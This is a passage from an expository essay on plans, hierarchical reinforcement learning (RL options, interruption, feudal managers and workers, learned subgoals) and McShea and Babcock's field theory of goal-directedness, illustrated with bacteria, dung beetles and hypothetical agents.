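Their example is a parcel that has to get from a warehouse to a café without delay. The high-level model contains only routes, and route C leads to a place where bad weather or road works may hold the parcel up. The supervisor can't prevent either, so it forbids route C, much as the rover's supervisor forbids leaving home, and permits route A followed by route B. The lower level then only has to examine the roads that make up the permitted routes. Route B can use either of two roads, one of which is open only to parcels travelling at night. This parcel is travelling at night, so the lower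 level permits both.

The method can fail if an event is controllable in the high-level model but the lower level can't control it separately from other events. Suppose a van making a delivery enters a yard, where a guard directs it to the front or back door of a building. A high-level supervisor might permit deliveries to the front and forbid those to the back. The lower level can't enforce this because it can only keep the van out of the yard, which prevents both deliveries.

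Banihashemi and colleagues therefore require that whenever the high-level supervisor can permit a certain set of actions and forbid the others, the lower level can allow some version of exactly those actions, and vice versa. They also require each completed sequence of detailed steps to correspond to only one high-level action. They prove that, under these conditions, filling in the high-level supervisor one action at a time permits the same behaviour as directly computing the maximally permissive supervisor for the detailed system, so the lower level keeps every option it could safely have.

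This is a stronger guarantee than the downward refinement property, which only ensures that a detailed plan exists. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) shows how a sound high-level model can also support planning, monitoring and explanation. All these guarantees are about models, though, so if the road map omits a place where the parcel might be late, a correctly derived supervisor may still send it there.

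### Partial plans in people

People also commit to plans before working out the details. The philosopher Michael Bratman made such partial plans central to his theory of intention. Suppose someone decides on Monday to go to a wedding in Leeds on Saturday. She hasn't decided how to travel or what to wear, and doesn't need to yet.

Her plan already rules out a shift at work on Saturday, because she couldn't do both. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility", and it works much like a supervisor's prohibitions. The plan also requires her to find some way of getting to Leeds. Bratman holds that a planner must fill in her plan at least as far as she believes is necessary at the time. She can leave the choice between train and car open on Monday, but if she still has no way of travelling on Saturday morning, her planning has gone wrong.

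The rover's supervisor imposed no such requirement, so the rover could stay at home forever without violating any prohibition. A plan comes closer to making her act, because it gives her a problem to solve by a certain time. But Bratman's demand is a standard of rationality, not a mechanism, so she can still fail to meet it by doing nothing.

Her plan also tends to stay in force, which Bratman calls stability. Stability helps to explain persistence, though the two are different. If she misses her train, she looks for the next one because she still intends to be at the wedding. If she had to decide again whether to go each time something went wrong, a small inconvenience might make her give up.

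The case for this arrangement depends on agents having limited time and attention. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) apply it to the design of artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They point out that the world can change in important ways while an agent is still reasoning. An agent that weighed every option against every other might finish too late to act on the answer. Plans reduce the work by narrowing what the agent has to consider.

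Their paper is a high-level specification of such an agent, later known as the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture, or IRMA. A short survey entry, *Bratman, Israel and Pollack*, lists its four main stores of information: beliefs, desires, intentions and a library of plans. One component suggests options by working out which plans could achieve the agent's current intentions, and another does so by looking for opportunities that arise as the world changes. A filter then removes the options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest.

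A strict filter would make the agent miss things that are worth a change of plan, so the design includes an override. In the wedding example, an invitation to the cinema on Saturday would fail the filter, and she would give it no further thought. An interview for a job she badly wants would also conflict with the wedding, but the override should let her consider it, though she may still decide to go to the wedding.

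### Plans that outlast their reasons

The drawback of stability is that a plan that stays in force by default may outlast the reasons for it. The couple might call off the wedding in an email she hasn't opened. She would go on turning down invitations for Saturday, and if she missed her train she would catch the next one. Judged by persistence and plasticity, she would be pursuing the goal of getting to Leeds very well.

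Constant review would prevent this, but it would remove most of the benefit of having a plan. Suppose that checking whether the wedding is still on takes effort she values at £1, and a pointless journey would cost her £40. A check that would certainly discover a cancellation is worthwhile only if the chance of one is above 1 in 40. For most weddings in most weeks the chance is lower, so she does better not to check. But she has to estimate that chance without checking, and she may be wrong in the cases where checking matters.

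Bratman responds that habits of reconsideration should be assessed by how well they serve the agent over time. On this view, she can reasonably leave her plan unreviewed even when a review would have helped. The worry is that this permits rule-worship, where someone sticks to a plan while seeing clearly that dropping it would be better. Bratman restricts his defence so that it does not permit this in reflective people. If she opens the email and reconsiders, the general usefulness of sticking to plans gives her no reason to board the train. He also conjectures that an unrestricted version might suit the designers of artificial planners better.

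The restriction covers someone who knows that her reasons for a plan no longer hold, but it can't help someone who has no occasion to find out. Storing the plan as "go to Leeds for the wedding" instead of "go to Leeds" would help, because any news about the wedding would then be directly relevant to the plan. Something would still have to bring that news to her attention, and the filter that saves her effort may keep it out.

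## RL options and subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning can sometimes calculate when to drop a course of action, because they assign a numerical value to each alternative. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and uses the resulting reward to improve its policy, the rule that selects an action in each state.

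Learning can be very slow if a system has to choose every small action separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the example of a controller that acts every 0.03 seconds. A one-minute task then takes 2,000 choices, and if the only reward comes at the end, the system has to work out which of them mattered. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher level picks a skill or a subgoal and leaves the small actions to a lower level. If the higher level picks one every three seconds, it makes only 20 choices during the task.

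### A course of action with a start and an end

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the RL option, which has three parts:

- a start set, the states in which the RL option is available
- a policy, which selects each action while the RL option runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For example, an RL option for opening a door is available only when there is a door. Its policy selects the actions of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and its stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. A single action, such as a muscle twitch, also counts as an RL option that always stops after one step. The higher level can therefore compare short and long courses of action in the same way.

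To make that comparison, it needs to forecast how each RL option will end, how long the option will take and how much reward it will bring. In *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, Botvinick and Weinstein (2014) give the example of buying cinema tickets online. The forecast might be a 95% chance of getting the tickets, a 3% chance that they have sold out and a 2% chance that the website hangs, without including the individual clicks.

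The value of a state s is the total reward the system can expect from there. If the system always picks the best RL option o, the value is

V(s) = max over o of [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

Here r(s, o) is the expected reward while o runs. The sum covers every state s′ in which o might stop, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability of stopping there, discounted by the number of steps taken. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a doorway with a value of 0.8 that takes five steps to reach contributes 0.9⁵ × 0.8, or about 0.47. A doorway with a value of 0.6 that takes three steps contributes about 0.44. If there is no reward along either route, the system should head for the farther doorway.

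### Four rooms

Sutton and colleagues' main example is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. An agent can try to move one cell up, down, left or right. The move succeeds two times in three, and otherwise the agent goes in one of the other three directions. Each room has two RL options, one for reaching each of its two hallways from anywhere in the room. The only reward is at the goal.

A planner can find the values by applying the equation repeatedly, starting from the goal. If the planner considers only single moves, accurate values spread outwards by one cell per round, so after two rounds most cells still have their starting value of zero. If the goal is in a hallway and the planner uses the hallway RL options instead, the first round gives accurate values for both neighbouring rooms and the second gives them for the whole grid.

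The result is less favourable when the goal is in the middle of a room. None of the hallway RL options leads to it, so an agent with only these options can reach it only by chance while walking between hallways. In learning experiments, Sutton and colleagues found that on the first attempt such an agent reached the goal sooner than one using single moves, but it did worse in the long run. Giving the agent both single moves and RL options solved this. However, Sutton and colleagues also cite work in which adding long RL options slowed planning.

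Shortening a plan helps more when the planner has a poor memory. *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* (Botvinick, Niv and Barto, 2009) describes a route that takes seven choices, or two if the agent already has RL options for the first four steps and the last three. Botvinick and Weinstein's simulations of the four rooms included planners that lost their place with a probability of 0.1 at each planning step. Such a planner would reach the end of the seven-choice plan 48% of the time and the end of the two-choice plan 81% of the time.

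### Why an RL option resembles a command

An RL option that runs to its end is closer to a command than to an option in the ordinary sense, so the name is misleading here. Once the higher level selects the option, the lower level must follow its policy until the stopping rule ends it. The start set comes closest to setting options, because it determines which courses of action are available in each state.

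An RL option can still differ greatly from a stored sequence of movements. Suppose the hallway is four cells away in a straight line. A fixed list of four moves gets the agent there only if every move succeeds, which has a probability of (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. The hallway RL option's policy selects each move according to where the agent is, so after a slip the agent heads for the hallway again. The policy also works from any cell in the room. The agent is therefore persistent and plastic with respect to the hallway, although the higher level has sent it only one signal.

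A fixed list of moves is also an RL option, because the definition allows a policy that ignores everything except the number of moves so far. Whether an RL option corrects its own errors therefore depends on its policy.

Even a responsive policy can persist too long. If several slips carry the agent close to the room's other hallway, and that route is now better, the agent will still go back to the first hallway.

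### Stopping early

Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent can safely interrupt an RL option when choosing again has a higher value. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with the current RL option o in state s, and V(s) the value of choosing again. If the agent stops whenever V(s) is higher than Q(s, o), its expected total reward from every state is at least as high as it would be without interruptions. It is strictly higher from any state where such an interruption could happen.

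The proof considers one interruption at a time. Suppose the agent stops one RL option early and then finishes every later one. It has exchanged a less valuable continuation for a more valuable one, so it can't be worse off on average. The same argument applies to every later interruption.

In one example, an agent crosses an open space with seven landmarks. Each RL option heads straight for one landmark and stops there. The best route that finishes every RL option takes 600 steps, while the best possible route takes 425. If the agent can interrupt an RL option before finishing it, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps. This removes 72% of the avoidable steps without any new planning. In another example, an agent has to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, but its first RL option brings the mass to a halt at position 1. The journey takes over 200 steps if the agent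 finishes that RL option, but 121 with interruption, because the mass no longer has to stop halfway.

The guarantee assumes that the values are correct and that the agent can see the state. The woman travelling to a cancelled wedding couldn't have used this rule, because the news was in an email she hadn't opened. The agent also has to learn more values to use the rule. Dietterich points out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that a higher level that only acts when a subtask ends needs values mainly for the states where subtasks can end. A higher level that can interrupt a subtask at any point also needs values for the states in between.

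In some systems, the higher level chooses a subtask at every time step. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes one such agent, which plays a cooking game and has twelve subtasks to choose from, such as fetching an onion or serving soup. The higher level can keep choosing the same subtask, but it doesn't have to.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much an agent loses by finishing its subtasks, and separate two sources of loss. The agent may execute its policy badly by failing to reconsider, or it may have learned a policy that suits the wrong way of executing it. They calculated both losses exactly for a small grid world where each step costs 1:

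| Higher-level policy | Finishes each subtask | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for finishing subtasks | 12 steps | 11 steps |
| Best for choosing again | 14 steps | 8 steps |

Letting the agent choose again before a subtask ends saves only one step if its policy is the best one for finishing subtasks. Learning a policy suited to choosing again saves three more. The lower-left figure is the highest because that policy selects subtasks as if the agent could drop them, but here the agent has to finish them.

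Liu and Jing also found that choosing again at every step does not always help. With two levels, it is at least as good as any other schedule, provided the higher level's policy was the best one for its original schedule. With more levels, restarting every decision from the top can reduce the total reward, because the levels in between may be choosing according to different rewards. Interrupting a subtask is also risky while the lower levels are still learning, because it can stop a lower level before it reaches the outcome that would have earned it a reward. They therefore recommend finishing subtasks while the agent explores and choosing again at every step once it has learned.

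### Managers that assign outcomes

In the four-rooms example, a programmer supplies the policy of each RL option. A higher level can instead assign a subgoal and leave the lower level to learn how to reach it. Sutton and colleagues do this for the hallways by giving the target hallway a subgoal value of 1 and everywhere else outside the room a value of 0. The agent then learns a policy that maximises this score, which is used only to train that option. They leave open where the subgoals come from.

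Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a system in which higher levels learn which subgoals to assign. The system searched for a target in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, and gave each region a learning program called a manager. A manager could order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search within the current region. Only the lowest level moved the agent. Systems in later papers usually have two levels, a manager and a worker.

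Under Dayan and Hinton's first principle, reward hiding, the manager rewards the worker for carrying out its order, whether or not this helps the manager achieve its own goal. Suppose the manager orders the worker east, but the target is to the south. The worker gets a reward for going east, even though this moves the agent away from the target, and gets nothing for going south, even if it finds the target.

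Reward hiding lets the worker learn before the manager knows which orders to give, because the worker is rewarded for carrying out an order even if it doesn't lead to the target. Suppose only one order in ten leads to the target early in training. If the worker were rewarded only for reaching the target, it would receive nothing for nine out of ten correctly executed orders. With reward hiding, it is rewarded for all ten. The worker can learn to go east reliably while the manager is still learning when going east is useful, and it keeps that skill if the target later moves.

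The second principle is information hiding. The worker receives its order but not the reason for it, and the manager receives the agent's position only as precisely as its own orders require. The top manager in the maze has to distinguish four quarters instead of 1,024 squares. But if a wall runs through a quarter, going east may take three steps from one side of the wall and thirty from the other, and the manager's information doesn't show which side the agent is on. Dayan and Hinton warn that this loss of detail can make a problem insoluble.

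Dayan and Hinton's system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first, because it wasted many moves trying to carry out impossible orders and searching the wrong regions. It later became much faster. When they moved the target, the system kept searching the old place for some time but then explored efficiently. They did little to tune either system, so the size of the difference in speed means little.

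A subgoal in this system resembles a reference value, except that the worker has to learn which actions bring the outcome about.

### The worker that takes the nearest door

Reward hiding can also make the whole system inefficient. Suppose a worker has to leave a room so that the agent can reach a target outside, and the room has two doors:

| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the target | Total |
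|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far door | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The worker's only subgoal is to leave the room, and it receives a reward of -1 for each step. It therefore takes the near door, which is 3 steps away, rather than the far door, which is 5 steps away. As a result, the agent needs 13 steps in total, whereas the route through the far door would have taken 7.

Dietterich used a similar maze to distinguish two kinds of optimality. A hierarchical policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy the hierarchy permits earns more reward overall. The 13-step route is recursively optimal, because the worker leaves the room as quickly as possible and the rest of the system then takes the shortest way to the target. It isn't hierarchically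 optimal, because the hierarchy also permits the worker to use the far door.

A hierarchically optimal policy is the best one its hierarchy allows, but it may be worse than the best possible policy. The 600-step route between landmarks was hierarchically optimal, but an agent free to choose every movement needed only 425 steps.

A programmer can correct the worker's choice with a pseudo-reward, an extra reward or penalty that applies only within the subtask. With a penalty of 10 for leaving by the near door and 2 for leaving by the far door, the worker's totals become 13 and 7, so it takes the far one. From this starting point, a penalty of 3 for the near door and none for the far one would be enough. The onward journey is eight steps longer from the near door, so without a pseudo-reward the worker chooses wrongly wherever the near door is closer by fewer than eight steps. If it is closer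 by more than that, the near door is the right choice.

The difficulty is knowing what lies beyond each door. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and revises them after solving the whole problem. It eventually finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but it may have to solve the problem so many times that the hierarchy saves no work. Dietterich used a cruder method that worked well on his test problems. He gave each subtask no penalty for ending in a good state and a large fixed penalty, such as 100, for ending in a bad one.

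The manager could also replace "leave the room" with "leave by the far door". The choice of door would then be a command, and the worker would choose only the route to it. The original subgoal let the worker choose a door without any information about how far each one was from the target.

Dietterich nevertheless aimed for recursive optimality, because a skill learned without regard to the wider task can be reused in many tasks. His example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, which has to collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. The full problem has 500 states, but driving to a given place requires distinguishing only the 25 squares, since the route doesn't depend on whether the passenger is in the taxi. The taxi can therefore learn a single skill for driving to each place and use it for both collecting and delivering.

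The value of a state also splits into parts that different subtasks can store. Suppose the passenger is one square north of the taxi. Moving north gives a reward of −1, and picking the passenger up gives another −1. Delivering them takes eight more actions, each with a reward of −1, and ends with a reward of 20, for a net 12. The value of the state is therefore −1 − 1 + 12, or 10, and the driving subtask needs to store only the first −1.

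A small mistake in defining a subgoal can prevent the system from ever reaching its goal. In Dietterich's maze, the subtask for the left-hand room ends when the robot leaves the room. He considers what would happen if a programmer defined the subtask for the right-hand room, which contains the target, in much the same way, so that it succeeds when the robot either reaches the target or leaves the room. From most positions a door is nearer than the target, so the robot would keep entering the right-hand room and leaving again forever, even though it completed each subtask successfully.

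### Learning what to ask for

Later systems learned their subgoals with neural networks. The manager in FeUdal Networks (2017) set directions for change in a learned representation of the world. In HIRO (2018), each subgoal specified a change in the agent's observed state, such as its position. Both levels of Director (2022) learned largely from trajectories generated with the system's own model of the environment. *S3* (2026) uses a two-level arrangement much like HIRO's. The manager specifies a change of state at fixed intervals, and the worker's reward depends on how close it gets to the resulting target.

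A manager that invents its own subgoals can set a subgoal that the worker can't reach, and the consequences depend on how the worker is rewarded. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) gives the usual feudal reward as 1 if the agent is in the subgoal state and 0 otherwise. With this reward, a worker with an unreachable subgoal never receives anything, so it learns nothing from trying. A reward for closeness provides some guidance, but if the subgoal is behind a wall and the route around it first leads away, the worker may learn to press against the wall instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists bad subgoals and poorly trained low-level skills as the typical failures of hierarchical systems.

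The worker also changes while the manager is learning. Suppose the manager gives the order "go to the north door" 100 times, and the worker succeeds in 10% of the first 50 attempts and 90% of the last 50, for an average of 50%. If the order "go to the south door" has always succeeded 60% of the time, a manager that relies on averages will prefer the south door, although the north door is now the better choice.

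Researchers have dealt in several ways with the problem that a worker's response to an order changes as the worker learns. Dayan and Hinton's managers learned from an order only when the levels below had obeyed it. HIRO replaces each of the manager's past orders with one that would probably have led the current worker to act as the old worker did. In one of the training schedules that Liu and Jing propose, each level finishes learning before the level above it enters its final stage of training. The manager then has a stable worker, but that worker can't learn any further skills the manager needs.

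Another failure occurs when a system learns the policies and stopping rules of its RL options together. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) note that the best-known method of this kind, option-critic, often ends up with degenerate RL options. For example, an RL option may stop after every step, which makes it no different from a single action. The interruption result suggests an explanation, because if stopping early never reduces the expected reward, learning from reward alone does not favour long RL options.

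### A hierarchy inside a sequence model

Kobayashi and colleagues tried to avoid this by looking for courses of action that a network had already learned. They trained sequence models, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order while avoiding walls. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The training data didn't say which location an agent was heading for, but the grid model came to represent it anyway. A simple classifier could read the current subgoal from the model's internal activity, and became more reliable as the model saw more of the agent's moves.

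For each subgoal, the researchers then trained a small controller that altered the activity in the middle of the network. When they switched on the right controllers in the right order, the model completed most of a set of new tasks that were longer than the training tasks and combined the locations in new orders. The controller set the destination, but the model still chose each movement from what it observed, so it could find its way round walls in new places.

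In the last stage, a second network learned to produce such controllers and to decide when to switch controllers, without labelled subgoals. Reinforcement learning then trained only the choice of controller. The system learned tasks that gave a reward only after it had visited every location in the right order, while standard reinforcement learning on the model's individual actions failed.

This is good evidence that a network can acquire reusable subgoals simply by learning to predict behaviour. The evidence for the training method is narrower. The researchers built every task from a small set of subgoals, which favours a method that discovers them, and they trained the models from scratch on these simple worlds. The method might help much less on tasks without such clear divisions.

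*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses subgoals written as text, each of which normally takes several actions, such as calls to software tools, to complete. Text can specify each action or only the desired result, so these agents would be well suited to a direct comparison of detailed instructions with assigned outcomes.

### Hierarchy or better exploration?

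A hierarchical system may learn faster than an ordinary one because it explores more widely, rather than because of the hierarchy itself. An agent that heads for a distant doorway covers more ground than one that makes a new random choice at each step, so it is more likely to come across the reward. Dayan and Hinton attributed their system's later speed to this kind of exploration.

In 2019 Ofir Nachum and colleagues tested why hierarchy helps, using simulated robots that had to navigate mazes and push blocks. They concluded that most of the benefit came from better exploration. Agents without a hierarchy did about as well when they used exploration methods that imitated its effects, such as sticking with one course of action for several steps.

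Exploration may not explain all the benefits of RL options. Kobayashi and colleagues report that their system was also better at working out which choices had led to the reward, as one would expect if it had far fewer choices to consider. Sutton and colleagues point out that RL options can also speed up calculating values, even if the agent never follows an option for more than a single step.

An agent that chooses again at every step can still be persistent. If a gust pushes it off course, it can recover without remembering a subgoal, because its learned values are higher for actions that lead towards the reward from its new position.

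## Guidance by a larger surrounding structure

An agent with learned values can find its way back from wherever it ends up. A structure outside the agent can also guide it back, if the structure is large enough to be present wherever the agent goes. The biologist Daniel McShea built a general theory of goal-directedness on this idea in 2012 and has since developed it with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock as field theory. According to the theory, a goal-directed entity moves or changes inside a larger structure, its field, which guides it without fixing each of its moves. McShea calls this guidance upper direction.

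One example is a homing torpedo, which steers by the sound that a target ship spreads through the surrounding water. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, it can still detect the sound and turn back. This ability to recover is called persistence. The torpedo also shows plasticity, because it can start from anywhere within range of the sound and still steer towards the ship.

In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) count as a field any physical structure that is larger than the things it encompasses. Their examples include the Earth's magnetic field, which guides sea turtles to the beach where they hatched, and the laws and customs that govern paying for a pack of gum. They contrast this upper direction with lateral direction, in which things of about the same size affect each other, as when two billiard balls collide.

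In McShea's *Teleology*, a helium balloon illustrates how upper direction combines with free movement. When someone moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, each helium atom inside also moves three centimetres left on average, though at any moment a particular atom may be travelling right. The average shift is upper direction. McShea calls the rest of the atom's movement, which comes from collisions, "free".

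In this theory, one diner asking another for the stuffing is an example of lateral direction, so a foreman's order to a worker would presumably be lateral too. The rules and expectations surrounding the foreman and the worker would be a field.

### Why a field must be large and fairly stable

McShea explains goal-directed behaviour by a larger structure that guides the entity. This structure already exists, and it extends over all the places where the entity might stray. Some people have suspected that goals act backwards in time, because a seed seems to grow towards a tree that doesn't exist yet, but McShea's explanation doesn't require this.

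In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) compare two watches. If an old mechanical watch runs slow, it stays slow until someone resets it. A modern watch that gets the time from a phone corrects itself anywhere within range of the signal. Outside that range, it cannot correct itself either.

To guide an entity, a field must be not only larger than the entity but also fairly independent of it, and it must change slowly enough for the entity to respond. A beetle that steered by a lamp fixed to its own head could not detect an error in its course, because the lamp would turn whenever the beetle did. The guide can still move, as when a moving ship guides a much faster torpedo. *Freedom and purpose in biology* (McShea, 2016) lists both conditions among the principles of hierarchy, stating that a single lower-level unit can hardly affect the higher level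 and that lower levels move quickly compared with it.

Under these principles, a field can guide the entities that together produce it. In a developing fruit fly, gradients of molecules run the length of the embryo and guide its division into segments. Cells produce the molecules, but no single cell contributes enough to change the gradient much. Because such a gradient is external to each cell but internal to the embryo, McShea and Babcock recommend always stating what a field is external to.

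They also argue that genes can't guide development by themselves, because a cell's genes contain no information about where the cell is in the embryo. This is a good argument against treating the genome as a complete list of instructions. But genes help determine what a cell does at a given concentration in the gradient, so they are more than machinery for following it.

### How much freedom a goal requires

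McShea holds that goal-directedness occurs at intermediate levels of freedom. An entity with too little direction wanders, while one with too much never leaves its course and so has nothing to recover from. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) make a similar point about the word "try", arguing that a lion would not need to try if it always caught the gazelle.

They find three ways an entity can move independently of a field. Something of similar size may knock the entity aside, as when a bacterium hits a grain of sand. Another field may overlap the first, as when wind blows a beach ball up a river against the current. Or the movement may come from inside the entity, as when an employee ignores an employer's demand to work harder.

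A simple hypothetical model separates two claims in this argument. At each move, an entity follows its field towards the goal with probability q. Otherwise, it is equally likely to move towards or away from the goal. Its score on Lee and McShea's measure of persistence is then q. The probability that it moves away from the goal and then follows the field on its next move is q(1 − q)/2.

| Strength of direction, q | Persistence score | Wrong moves followed by a directed one, per 100 moves |
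|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number of recoveries peaks at an intermediate amount of freedom, as expected from McShea's argument. But the persistence score keeps rising beyond that point and is highest for a beeline. A torpedo in still water may never stray, yet it would correct its course if a current pushed it off. Freedom gives an entity chances to show that it can recover, which makes its goal-directedness easier to recognise, but this doesn't show that goal-directedness itself depends on an intermediate amount of freedom.

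### A bacterium climbing towards food

*E. coli*, the theory's main example, has a great deal of freedom in how it moves. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope. Without a gradient, a cell swam in a fairly straight line for about 0.9 seconds on average, tumbled for about 0.1 seconds, and set off in a new direction. In a gradient of a substance that attracts the cells, these straight runs lasted longer when a cell was swimming up the gradient and about as long as usual when it was swimming down.

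This small difference is enough to move a cell up the gradient. Suppose a cell swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres a second, with runs of 1.1 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down it, each followed by a tumble of 0.1 seconds. It gains 2 micrometres every 2.3 seconds, so it climbs a millimetre in about 19 minutes, compared with 50 seconds if it swam straight. Its persistence score would be about 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Lee and McShea measured over most of a real gradient.

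Babcock and McShea argue that the gradient determines how much longer a favourable run lasts, while the tumbling and the direction of each new run come from inside the cell and so are free. They add that nothing inside the bacterium contains information that could orient it up the gradient.

That last claim needs qualifying, because the cell has a short memory. It detects whether it is moving up the gradient by comparing the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this kind of comparison in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a related bacterium. When they suddenly moved the cells into a higher but uniform concentration of an attractant, the cells tumbled less for a while, even though no direction led to a higher concentration. The information comes from outside the cell, as field theory requires, but the cell senses only a change over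 time at its own surface, and it needs an internal record to do so.

### Beetles that lose the sky

A dung beetle that has made a ball of dung has to get it away from the pile before another beetle steals it. The quickest escape is a straight line, which is hard to keep to while pushing a ball over rough ground. Beetles stay on course using cues that vary with species and conditions, including polarised light and the Milky Way.

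In 2013 Marie Dacke and colleagues tested this by fitting beetles with small caps. On clear, moonless nights, beetles in transparent caps kept to fairly straight paths, while beetles in opaque caps wandered. In a planetarium, beetles could keep straight when the projector showed only the Milky Way. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea treat the capped beetles' behaviour as confirming what one would expect from field theory.

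They also consider two ways a beetle might manage without the sky. It could follow a built-in map, but any mismatch with the ground might send it the wrong way. It could instead repeat a stored series of footfalls, but one knock could ruin the route, as with the blind list of steps. The caps are good evidence that these beetles had neither.

The evidence doesn't support the further claim that the light carries information about where the pile is. The stars look the same from both sides of a dung pile. Before setting off, the beetle records the pattern overhead, then holds its heading by comparing the sky with this record, which researchers call a celestial snapshot. If someone carried the beetle to the other side of the pile, the same heading could take it straight back into the pile.

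In feedback control terms, the stored heading is the reference value, and the sky lets the beetle sense its error. An earlier experiment by Dacke and colleagues fits this description. When they used a filter to rotate the pattern of polarised moonlight by 90 degrees, the beetles changed course by close to 90 degrees, so they were still holding their heading relative to the pattern.

It is less certain that guidance must always come from outside. Babcock and McShea (2021) describe field theory as an observed regularity about goal-directed systems, not a definition, and argue that such systems are never directed internally. A rocket with gyroscopes and accelerometers seems to be an exception, because it can correct for a gust without any beacon by sensing its own turning and acceleration. Its small errors add up, though, so on a long journey an occasional check against the stars or a satellite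 makes its guidance much more reliable.

### Wants as fields

McShea extends the theory to human motives. He imagines going to the post office with a letter. He stops to pick up the newspaper, takes a phone call and makes a detour round a closed road, but he still gets there. His want to post the letter doesn't specify any of these movements, but it persists and brings him back to the errand after each interruption.

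On McShea's account, a want is a large-scale state of the brain, and it contains the parts that produce thoughts and movements. He points out that wants seem large and change more slowly than thoughts, and that people can't usually change them by deciding to. In *Recent Research*, he calls this application of the theory speculative.

The theory's physical claim is its least secure part. A state can seem large without occupying much of the brain. In MacDonnell and Flynn's experiments, current at small points in the hypothalamus readied a cat's whole attack. Hormones fit the theory better because they circulate through the body and affect many tissues at once. But the account of motivation as potentiation explains the same lasting, unspecific influence without requiring one structure to surround another. The important features seem to be that the state reaches many lower units and outlasts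 their individual acts.

McShea also draws on David Hume, who argued that reason alone never motivates anyone. A purely logical being might work out that a charging bear will eat it and still do nothing, because it can't deduce from this whether it should care. *Machine wanting* (2013) concludes that a machine built on pure logic would never want anything. If Hume is right, the motive has to come from something besides logic, but his argument gives no reason to think that this something is large or contains other parts of the mind.

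### Agency as control from inside

Babcock and McShea argue that an organism can direct itself, even if guidance comes from outside the thing being guided, because an organism contains fields of its own. When one of these fields directs a smaller part of the organism, the organism is directing itself, and this is what they mean by agency.

They compare two swimmers who both move away from a beach. A rip current carries one out, whatever she does. The other swims out to escape the noise of some children. The noise is outside her, but her desire for quiet directs her muscles, so her movement is agential, unlike the first swimmer's.

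They use Daniel Dennett's definition of control, which he attributes to B. F. Skinner: A controls B if changes in A are reliably reflected in changes in B. Control in this sense differs from mere causation. Someone who throws dice causes them to land as they do, but can't control which numbers come up. Agency can therefore exist in a fully deterministic world.

Agency also comes in degrees. An organism has more agency if it has more levels of nested fields and more such systems operating side by side. A beetle has separate systems for steering by the sky, avoiding obstacles and following smells, so it has more agency than a bacterium. Babcock and McShea treat the number of levels and systems only as a rough guide, since many nested parts make strong control likely but don't guarantee it.

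They attribute some agency to hurricanes as well. Warm, moist air rising from the ocean produces rotation, which then shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it, so the hurricane directs parts of itself.

### A falling rock and an aimless bacterium

Field theory implies that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally. Many people will resist this conclusion. Gravity surrounds the rock and directs it to the bottom. The rock has almost no agency, because it has no significant internal levels and controls no part of itself.

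Babcock and McShea defend calling the rock's movement goal-directed by pointing out that it has a clear end. They add that a theory excluding such cases gives an impoverished account of goal-directedness. They also see an advantage for the study of life's origin. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, researchers can look for intermediate cases between the simplest physical systems and the first organisms. Anyone who restricts it to life has to explain why the two appeared at exactly the same time. *The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, instead attributes "wantlike" behaviour to amoebas and thermostats but not to rocks.

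The result depends heavily on which end one treats as the goal. McShea and Babcock say that a thrown ball lacks persistence because it doesn't return to its original path after a gust of wind. Yet gravity brings the ball to the ground just as it brings the rock to the bottom of the well. If "the ground" counts as the ball's goal, the ball is as persistent as the rock. The rock also recovers from few disturbances. If it lands on a ledge halfway down, it stays there, even if one move sideways would let it fall to the bottom. A low score for the rock is reasonable, but the theory can't give any score without a way to choose the goal.

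The other surprising consequence, according to Babcock and McShea, is that the bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one. Its own parts determine where it goes until it enters a gradient, which then takes over some of that control. They say a beetle likewise gains agency when an experimenter covers its eyes, though it becomes more aimless.

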